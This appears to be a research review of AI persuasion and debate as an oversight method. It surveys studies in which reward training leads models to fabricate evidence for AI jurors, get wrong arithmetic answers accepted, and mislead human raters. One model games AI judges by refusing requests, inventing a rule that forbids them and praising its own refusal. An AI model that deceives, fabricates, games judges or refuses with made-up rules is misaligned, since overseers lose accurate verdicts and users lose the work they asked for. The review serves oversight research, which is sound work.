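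The experiment also failed to reproduce the result about certainty. These models used fewer maximizers (words like "absolutely" and "completely") than the human persuaders did, and controlling for these words didn't reduce the models' advantage. Claude's use of them in the quiz may have been particular to one generation of models, or such words may have mattered more in a short chat about trivia, where people had little else to judge by.

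### Do models sound like people who change minds?

Models and people differ more in style. In their study of ChangeMyView, Dönmez and Falenska also had three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) reply to the posts, then used the same classifiers to compare these replies with the winning human comments. Nearly every model reply expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", although trust was among the rarest features of winning human comments. The models were also much more likely to express support. Their odds of conveying knowledge were 47% lower and their odds of conveying similarity were 39% lower, although these were the two features most associated with success among people.

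Models that simply copied winning or typical comments would not write like this. Preference training is a likelier source, because human raters tend to reward polite and agreeable replies. If so, the habit came from people's verdicts rather than their arguments. Dönmez and Falenska also showed crowdworkers 100 pairs, each with a human comment that had changed the poster's mind and a GPT-3.5 reply that the poster never saw. In 83 pairs, most of the workers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The result shows only what raters expect to be persuasive, but that still matters because preference training uses those expectations.

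The low score for knowledge seems to conflict with the evidence on information density, but the models in the Reddit comparison were older and weren't told to use facts. The classifier also detects an informative tone and doesn't count claims. Other researchers have found nearly the opposite. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Timm and colleagues found in 2025 that models appeal to logic more often than people do, while people more often express support and trust. These results are inconsistent, so a model's style probably depends more on its training and instructions than on fixed traits inherited from human text.

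Models and people also differ in how much their confidence varies. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models and asked each debater to state privately its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% before the debaters had seen any opposing argument to 83% by the end. In most debates, both sides ended up putting their chances above 75%. Human college debaters in an earlier study were similarly overconfident, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more (a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models). A model's confidence may therefore be even less useful as evidence than a person's, because it changes so little from case to case. These estimates were private, however, and a debater's speeches might sound more or less certain.

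### Evidence or an appeal to plausibility?

On a reassuring reading of these results, models persuade by supplying claims that anyone can check, while people rely more on personality and technique. In 71% of their conversations in the first two 2026 experiments, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts. When the researchers capped the length and speed of the models' replies, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

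Five to ten months after the conversations, the models still had a small effect of 1.9 points, 14% of the original, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Dual-process theories predict a different pattern for opinions based on superficial cues. If the models had merely overwhelmed listeners with their messages, those listeners' opinions should have drifted back faster than the opinions of people who had talked with a slower human.

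A long list of specific claims may also persuade because it looks like evidence. Participants in the 2026 experiments were very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

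Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. If so, density works like confident wording, and a judge learns nothing from hearing twenty claims for one answer when the debater could have produced twenty for either.

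An experiment on conspiracy theories helps to separate these possibilities, because a fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories as false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, arguments in favour raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and arguments against lowered it by 12.1. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments in favour as stronger and more informative. However, large changes were more common after arguments against a theory, with 16% of participants changing their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% after arguments in favour.

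Checking the model's claims could help a judge tell which side it was arguing, especially when a claim was clearly false. In a second experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, 22.8% of the claims it made for conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 4.5% of those it made against them. Suppose a judge starts at even odds about which kind of conversation they are reading and checks one claim at random. If the claim is clearly false, the likelihood ratio is 22.8/4.5, or about 5, so the judge should be about 83% sure that the model is promoting a conspiracy theory. If it isn't, the ratio is 77.2/95.5, or about 0.8, and the judge's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 45%.

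In a third experiment, the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked almost as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Its arguments in favour raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 in the second experiment. The missing falsehoods may not explain the whole drop, because the instruction may also have made the model argue for the theories less forcefully. The model still shifted people towards theories that were mostly false, although only 6% of its claims were clearly false. This resembles paltering, and fact-checking each claim separately wouldn't stop it.

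The political experiments suggested that false claims were a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. The conspiracy experiments suggest that how much false claims help depends on the conclusion being defended. A persuader with good evidence can do without them, but one defending a false answer, such as an oversight model assigned to a wrong answer, may need them.

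Asking for facts doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the same kind of instruction to use information gave no overall advantage. It raised the share of people persuaded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4% to 20.3%, but cut the share for GPT-5 from 20.4% to 11.0%. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers didn't change opinions more. Suggestions for action, such as calling a representative, were strongly associated with opinion change, but a model may make them mainly to people who are already changing their minds. The study covered only two policies and rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, so it doesn't refute the studies that found facts persuade.

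The evidence favours a mixture of the two readings. Claims seem to persuade partly through their content, since the case for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive when false claims were barred. But listeners rarely notice which claims are false, so a dense stream of claims can persuade someone who doesn't check them just by sounding plausible. People use this tactic too, on a smaller scale, and a model could overuse it without having inherited any special trick.

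### What opinion studies can say about oversight

Most of these experiments asked for opinions on questions with no known right answer, including the policy questions in the political studies and most ChangeMyView posts. Researchers can check individual claims in these conversations, but not whether a listener who changed their mind moved closer to the truth. The results can therefore show which techniques a reward for persuasion would favour and whether those techniques come with more false statements, but not whether a judge would become less accurate. Only the quiz measured accuracy directly, though the conspiracy experiments come close because nearly all the theories were false.

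A method that changes people's opinions may not get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether conversations with AI models led people to sign real petitions. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across conditions, effects on opinions and effects on signatures were uncorrelated. A judge's verdict is more like a stated opinion than a signature, so the results on opinions are probably the better guide for oversight.

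The same limit applies to an experiment that used a debate format. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times and in different words, then kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief. The models then argued both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

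All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they already favoured. But another AI judge, which compared single arguments without knowing who had written them, rated the arguments models made against their own view as clearer and more relevant. When the researchers let the models choose a side and described a judge likely to disagree with them, the models often switched from their usual answer to the one that would suit the judge. They seldom switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

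Models may have had an advantage when defending their own view because the judge shared it, which would make the result less encouraging for debate. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer regardless of which model defended it about 85% of the time. If the debaters and the judge had learned similar opinions from similar training, a debater defending its own view would usually have been defending the judge's view too. An experiment could separate the effect of the debater's view from that of the judge's by recording the judge's opinion before the debate and using questions with known answers, including some that the debaters get wrong.

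## Would the tricks appear without human arguments to copy?

Reward can teach a model to mislead even if nobody gives it human debates to imitate. The evidence comes from experiments in which one model argues or answers, a judge scores it and no opponent replies. But every model tested had learned from human text in pretraining, so the experiments don't show what a model would do if it had never seen a human argument.

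### Rewarding a prosecutor for convictions

Wei and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, using 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, such as what a constable found under a bed. One model plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. Another plays the juror and sees only a case summary and what the prosecutor says. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

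The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from Alibaba, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. The team gave each prosecutor 100 steps of reward training. The reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting belief in guilt, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third speech, and $r_f$ is a score for following the required format. The formula doesn't include whether the defendant was guilty or whether the evidence was real. The instructions did tell the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but ignoring them cost it nothing.

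Against a stubborn juror, who started out 10% sure of guilt, training raised the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one, so the juror ended about 96% sure on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, the smaller prosecutor fabricated evidence in nearly all of its games against the stubborn juror, and in 73% of its games against a neutral juror, who started at 50%. A prosecutor probably has more to gain from inventing stronger evidence when the juror is reluctant.

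One case concerned a sailor's stolen bag. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%, explaining that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second speech, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession, supplying evidence the juror had said was missing. The prosecutor also cited a surveillance video from a public house, although the trial was held no later than 1913.

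The prosecutors also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles the team had not trained them on, and the larger model's count of fabrications more than doubled. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern with simulated audiences. Their training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, and in simulated elections it raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

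The Old Bailey juror was unusually easy to deceive because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The same model also served as the auditor that counted fabrications, and it could find them when it had the evidence list. So the juror may have failed more from lack of access to the evidence than from lack of skill. The count is also slightly uncertain. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the AI auditor's labels across 30 games, but those games came from untrained prosecutors and ones trained with penalties for misconduct, not from the prosecutors that fabricated most.

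Wei and colleagues don't report whether the juror became worse at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones. Game theory gives some help here. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what information to reveal and the receiver knows how the sender chooses. If the receiver updates correctly, then

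$$\mathbb{E}[\mu] = \mu_0$$

or in words, the receiver's belief averaged over all cases ends where it started. Strong evidence can raise it in some cases only if the lack of such evidence lowers it in others. A juror who was right to start at 10% and then averaged 96% must therefore have been misled. The catch is that the researchers chose the 10% rather than estimating it from the trials, so some of the shift may have corrected a starting belief that was too low.

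Cheng and You also show that reward can make a model more persuasive in a setting designed around selective disclosure rather than lies. They trained a small Llama model on claims from ChangeMyView and other collections of human arguments, rewarding it for moving an AI receiver towards the claim, and the gains carried over to other receivers. Selective disclosure can still mislead a judge. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, the largest cause of wrong verdicts was evidence that a dishonest consultant withheld.

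### Which strategies paid

To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as aligned, including logical appeals and expert endorsement, and 11 as misaligned, including false information and threats. Because some cases are easier to win and some models and instructions are more persuasive overall, they subtracted the average effects of case, model and instructions from both the juror's final belief and the record of whether the prosecutor used a strategy. They then measured the correlation between the remainders.

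Three misaligned strategies were among those most strongly associated with conviction: misrepresenting real evidence, inventing evidence, and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe or decide). Training also increased these three the most. Some aligned strategies, including logical appeals and anchoring (setting an early reference point), were also associated with higher belief, but inventing a confession may be easier than finding a better inference from the available evidence.

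The correlations don't prove that a strategy caused the higher belief, because a prosecutor might claim 90% certainty mainly when a case is already going well. The label "aligned" covers time pressure, appeals to scarcity and playing to confirmation bias, all of which can move a juror further than the evidence warrants, so counting only the 11 misaligned strategies will miss some misleading ones.

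### Deception or hallucination?

A prosecutor that invents a document might be lying, or it might have lost track of which documents exist. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in the following way:

1. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor at steps 0, 50 and 100 of training.
2. They showed each claim to the prosecutor as it stood at each of those steps, with the evidence list, and asked whether the claim was a true fact about the case.
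3. They asked again in the middle of the trial, just before the speech that had contained the claim, and said that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record.

If the model labels the claim false, it can recognise the fabrication, so making the claim anyway looks like deception. If it labels the claim true, the team counts the claim as a hallucination.

They found that fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, presumably because they were more blatant. But later versions of the model made more mistakes than earlier ones on any fixed set of claims, so training also weakened the model's ability to tell real evidence from invented evidence. Mistakes were more common in the middle of the trial than outside it.

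The mid-trial result is harder to interpret than the team suggests. A model rewarded for three speeches of advocacy might keep advocating when the judge interrupts with a question, so its answer of "true" could be another lie rather than a sign of confusion. The question asked outside the trial avoids most of this problem. Prosecutors trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly also used misaligned strategies about as often as before, which is weak evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause.

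### Wrong answers that look right

Reward can produce misleading output even when a task leaves almost no room for rhetoric. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school arithmetic problems and then judge its own answers without access to the solutions. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. A separate check compared every answer with the correct number, but neither the model nor the judge had access to the results.

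After two rounds the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In the most conservative of three runs, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. It had been about 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, and this ratio fell to 1.07. An accepted answer therefore had about a 28% chance of being right before training and about 21% afterwards, which is hardly better than the 20% chance for an answer picked without the judge.

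The reward caused this, because the same training with correct answers as the reward left the judge's acceptance rate almost unchanged and slightly improved accuracy. Judges not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers, with a Llama judge's rate rising from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. When all three judges had to agree, 55% of wrong answers still passed. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and tidily structured, with bad arithmetic, so they persuaded by looking plausible, without confident wording or borrowed authority.

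Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was shown, compared with 72% when its instructions merely told it to recompute. This simple defence works because this judge can solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, the smallest judge did worse when it committed to its own solution first, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The defence would therefore be weakest on questions the judge can't solve, which are the ones oversight is meant for.

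The main result also comes from a model that Zhou had handicapped by suppressing its reasoning. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 percentage points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two, so whether a model finds the weakness depends partly on chance.

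### When people's approval sets the reward

The best-known test with human judges is older, and its model did have human arguments to copy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from the debates of Michael and colleagues, then trained it with a reward model that predicted human approval. One version of the reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about stories, and another from the website Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' replies. Finally, 35 people judged whether the trained model's answer about a story was right, with three minutes to decide.

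The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. Acceptance rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second. The model had fabricated evidence even before reward training, but sometimes the evidence was nonsensical or the argument switched from one answer to the other partway through. Reward training made the arguments consistent and the fabricated evidence believable.

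The fabrication probably didn't come from the human debaters, who quoted real passages. A model that imitates the form of a quotation without having the passage has to make one up. A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, makes this explanation more likely. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the stories. The persuader therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by sounding convincing.

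When Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems and switched to a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and had no human evaluators. The change of model also mattered, because the hacking disappeared even when they restored the shortened stories, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they had hidden the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent people with no time to check a long text.

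The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. The reply makes a fair point about oversight, though, because oversight models are meant to help judges who can't check the answer themselves. Still, the experiment doesn't represent that case well, because an oversight model usually has more information than its judge, while the persuader in this experiment mostly had none either.

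Their programming experiment separates imitation from reward more clearly. The starting model had learned to imitate correct programs written by people. It was then rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which is roughly how human evaluators checked them. After training, people accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The wrong programs were harder to read, and they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Nobody had shown the model wrong programs designed to pass a quick check. Chandna and colleagues point out that a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense code, so the reward may not explain all of the loss of readability.

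Models trained without human arguments could therefore still learn misleading moves from human verdicts, even if the people giving them are unbiased. If confident wording is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, a reward model will correctly learn to give it some credit, and will keep doing so after reward training has made every answer confident. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong, as we would expect if the flaw was in the approval reward.

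An AI judge may reward different tactics than a human judge would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared AI models' verdicts on persuasive arguments with people's and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to overlap with the topic and signs of credibility than people did, and less to novelty and emotion. The forged documents in the Old Bailey games may therefore reflect what works on an AI juror more than what works on people. But AI judges learned from human writing, and usually from human ratings too, so replacing the human judge doesn't remove human influence from the reward.

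### Selecting old moves or finding new ones

Reward training could increase a misleading move in two ways. It could select a move the model had already learned from human text, or it could find one that no person would use. The mathematics of the usual method favours selection. Developers often add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_0$. The best model under that penalty gives an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

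$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a move earns 0.5 more reward than the alternatives and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148. A move the model initially used 1% of the time would rise to 60%, while one it used once in a million times would rise to only 0.015%.

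*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes from this kind of formula that training on human feedback can't create an ability to which the starting model gives zero probability. That is true but rules out little, because language models give almost every text some tiny probability. In practice, the reward can reinforce a move only if it turns up while the model is generating attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that real discovery usually needs something that changes which outputs the model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information.

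Training seems to have selected for fabrication in the Old Bailey games rather than created it, since the untrained prosecutors already invented about one claim per game. Even the surveillance video combines a kind of evidence familiar from modern writing with an old trial. The belief coercion is slightly harder to explain, because no Victorian prosecutor told a jury that the probability of guilt was now 98%, as the larger model did. But the model's instructions mentioned prior beliefs and Bayes' rule, so the words still came from people, in this case the researchers who wrote the prompt rather than anyone trying to persuade a jury.

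Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the best candidate for a trick that a model discovered rather than copied, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained models on general requests such as writing an essay, with rewards from small AI judges that reasoned before giving a score. The small judges had learned from the reasoning and scores of a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, which also gave the final assessment. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to get very high scores by declining the request, inventing a rule that forbade it, and adding a note to the judge that praised the refusal. The researchers found this pattern throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected.

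The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. In a creative writing test, it beat answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. It would be useless in a human debate, because a person who asked for an essay would notice that they hadn't received one. It therefore seems unlikely that the model learned the whole strategy from people trying to persuade each other. The strategy's parts are more familiar, since chat models learn to refuse requests and people write favourable assessments of their own work.

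Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the models had discovered something. Selection could produce the same curve by steadily favoring a move the models already made, but rarely. If a move started at one output in 100,000 and its odds grew by 1.5% at each step, it would still make up less than 1% of outputs after 460 steps but would pass half at about step 773.

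### How to tell selection from discovery

The most direct test is to sample the starting model many times, before reward training, and check whether the trick appears. Researchers have used this test for problem solving, with conflicting results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 29 mathematics problems changed from wrong to right after reward training, and the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly reports that training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but cut the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three points.

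Results on other tasks suggest that reward can add abilities the starting model lacked. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents on knowledge tasks, found that two attempts by the trained model beat 16 by the starting model. However, 16 attempts could easily miss a rare ability that the starting model already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) went up to 512 attempts and still found a gap, but only when the model had first learned the separate skills that the task combined. Reward then seemed to teach it how to combine them. The refusal strategy might have developed in the same way, by combining human or chatbot habits into something nobody had written.

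To run the test on persuasion, researchers would sample many thousands of replies from the untrained Llama model and count those in which it refused, invented a rule and praised itself. They could also calculate the probability that the untrained model assigns to the trained model's outputs, which would reveal moves too rare to find by sampling. If the moves were common, that would point to selection. If the combination never appeared, that would support discovery, although it might still occur too rarely for the sample to detect.

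Even a clear result would show only what the starting model could already do, not that it learned the move from human arguments. The model could also have picked it up from chatbot training or from text by other models, which is increasingly common in pretraining data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders usually can't search it for the move. *Echo Chamber* (2025) calls this a major confounder in research on reward training. It avoids the problem by pretraining its own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reward training then amplified one style of answer from the mixture and suppressed the others.

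The same design could answer the question about persuasion. Researchers would pretrain two small models on the same text, adding human arguments for only one of them, and then reward both for convincing the same judge. If only the model trained on arguments began to mislead, human examples would matter a great deal. If both did, but the model without arguments took longer, the examples would have sped up the learning of tricks that models can learn from reward alone. The judge would have to be free of human habits, or at least identical for both models, because its preferences could lead both to the same tricks. The experiment could also fail if the small model with no arguments in its training data never learned to argue well enough to mislead anyone.

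## Do judges still fall for these moves when an opponent can reply?

In a debate, the opponent can point out a fallacy or quote a passage that the other side left out. This can't happen in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one side. Experiments with finished debates suggest that having an opponent usually makes human judges more accurate, though the results for AI judges are mixed. Rhetoric can still shift verdicts, by about nine percentage points in the most direct test. None of these experiments used the verdicts to train the debaters.

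### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Each side gave three speeches to lay out favourable facts, argue its case and rebut the opponent. The instructions barred debaters from inventing facts. Judges saw only the debate.

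The team then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include one of four persuasive moves:

- Anchoring: the debater kept interpreting the case through the facts in its opening speech.
- Fallacies: the debater repeatedly used one faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the debater used legal or forensic vocabulary that added nothing to the argument.
- Verbosity: the debater used more words and gave an extra supporting reason.

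Each story had one clean debate and 16 manipulated ones (four moves, two sides, two versions), for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit.

| Who used the move | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---:|
| Nobody | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues define the average shift as half the gap between the last two rows. It was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The shift was unwarranted because the moves appeared equally often on the true and false sides, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 1 and makes them no evidence of which side was true.

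Compared with the clean debates, second speakers gained 21 points from using a move, while first speakers lost four. Only 72 people judged clean debates, so the first speakers' small loss could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that both speakers benefit equally.

It also doesn't establish which move works best. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. With about 75 judges for each move, neither the individual estimates nor the differences between them were statistically significant. The verbosity estimate may also include the effect of the extra reason, which is more than a change of style.

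Judges were poor at noticing the moves. When asked after their verdict, 55% reported bias in manipulated debates and 49% reported it in clean ones. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the biased side. These judges sided with the biased side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the move may have helped them resist it, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. Neither experience with debating or judging nor familiarity with the bias reliably protected judges.

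Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the moves. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In clean debates the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a first-speaker advantage, but the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The comparison is therefore also between stories of different difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story. To isolate the effect of order, the team would have had to swap the speakers within each story.

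One story shows how a plausible detail can distract judges from better evidence. A diamond necklace disappears at a party, and the culprit's high heels left marks in the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons, many of whom focused on the pockets.

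### Did the opponent really reply?

The experiment is seriously limited as a test of debate because the team left the other side's speeches unchanged when it added a move. The opponent's rebuttal therefore addressed the original argument and never mentioned the jargon or the fallacy. A live opponent might have pointed out the trick and reduced its effect, or might have missed it, as most judges did.

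The team also screened the moves before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the team kept it only if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away. Otherwise the team generated a new version. This probably made the moves stronger than typical rhetoric, although a debater trained to win might find even stronger ones. The researchers told the models to use these moves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would learn them from human arguments.

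### Debates that made people more accurate

Two other experiments let debaters argue without instructions to use particular tricks, and measured judges' accuracy before and after.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates on technical topics that most people know little about. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

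In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with stronger opinions: 34 held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 were sceptics. The judges assessed claims, for example that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

| Experiment | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
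|---|---|---:|---:|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy in both experiments, and consultancy did not. The gain in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks because its debate judges started below chance, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The consultancy judges started near 50%, so they couldn't improve in this way.

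In the COVID-19 results, consultants who argued against a judge's initial answer corrected 75% of wrong answers but also overturned 51% of right ones. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. So the opponent helped these judges mainly by stopping them from abandoning correct answers.

Sceptics gained about as much from debate as mainstream judges did, improving from 62.0% to 69.0%. But they also improved with a consultant, from 59.3% to 64.3%, and for sceptics the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate claims and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

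Debate also improved judges' confidence ratings, though they remained too confident. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one side. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the most confident 28% of judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample. In the detective debates, by contrast, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

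### How both findings can hold

These results are compatible, because debate can give judges better evidence while rhetoric still affects verdicts when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the detective stories, judges were right about 51% of the time in clean debates, hardly better than guessing, so the arguments gave most of them no decisive reason to choose either side.

In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted, using a move multiplies by 1.44 the odds that a judge picks the side using it. If we assume the same factor applies to easier questions, we get the following accuracies.

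| Accuracy with no move | Only the true side uses a move | Only the false side uses a move |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 59% | 41% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% |
| 90% | 93% | 86% |
| 98% | 99% | 97% |

When the false side uses one of these moves, the judge's accuracy falls by nine points if the judge would otherwise be guessing, but by only one point if the judge would otherwise be almost sure to be right.

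We can also apply the factor to the COVID-19 debates, where accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. If the true and false sides were equally likely to use a move, average accuracy would be about 69.5%, so nearly all of the gain would remain. If only the false side used one, accuracy would fall to 62%, erasing the gain. This is only an illustration, because the factor comes from a different experiment. But it shows why an improvement in average accuracy doesn't rule out misleading rhetoric, and why it matters whether the false side uses the moves more than the true side does.

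An experimenter could add a condition to the detective study in which the opponent sees the manipulated speech and writes a new rebuttal. The difference between the shifts with and without the new rebuttal would show how much a real reply protects judges.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

AI judges benefited from debate less consistently than people did. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve.

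Elasky and colleagues ran proposer-and-critic debates in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

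In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked less once they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. People in the weight-guessing experiment similarly bought less feedback on confident advisers.

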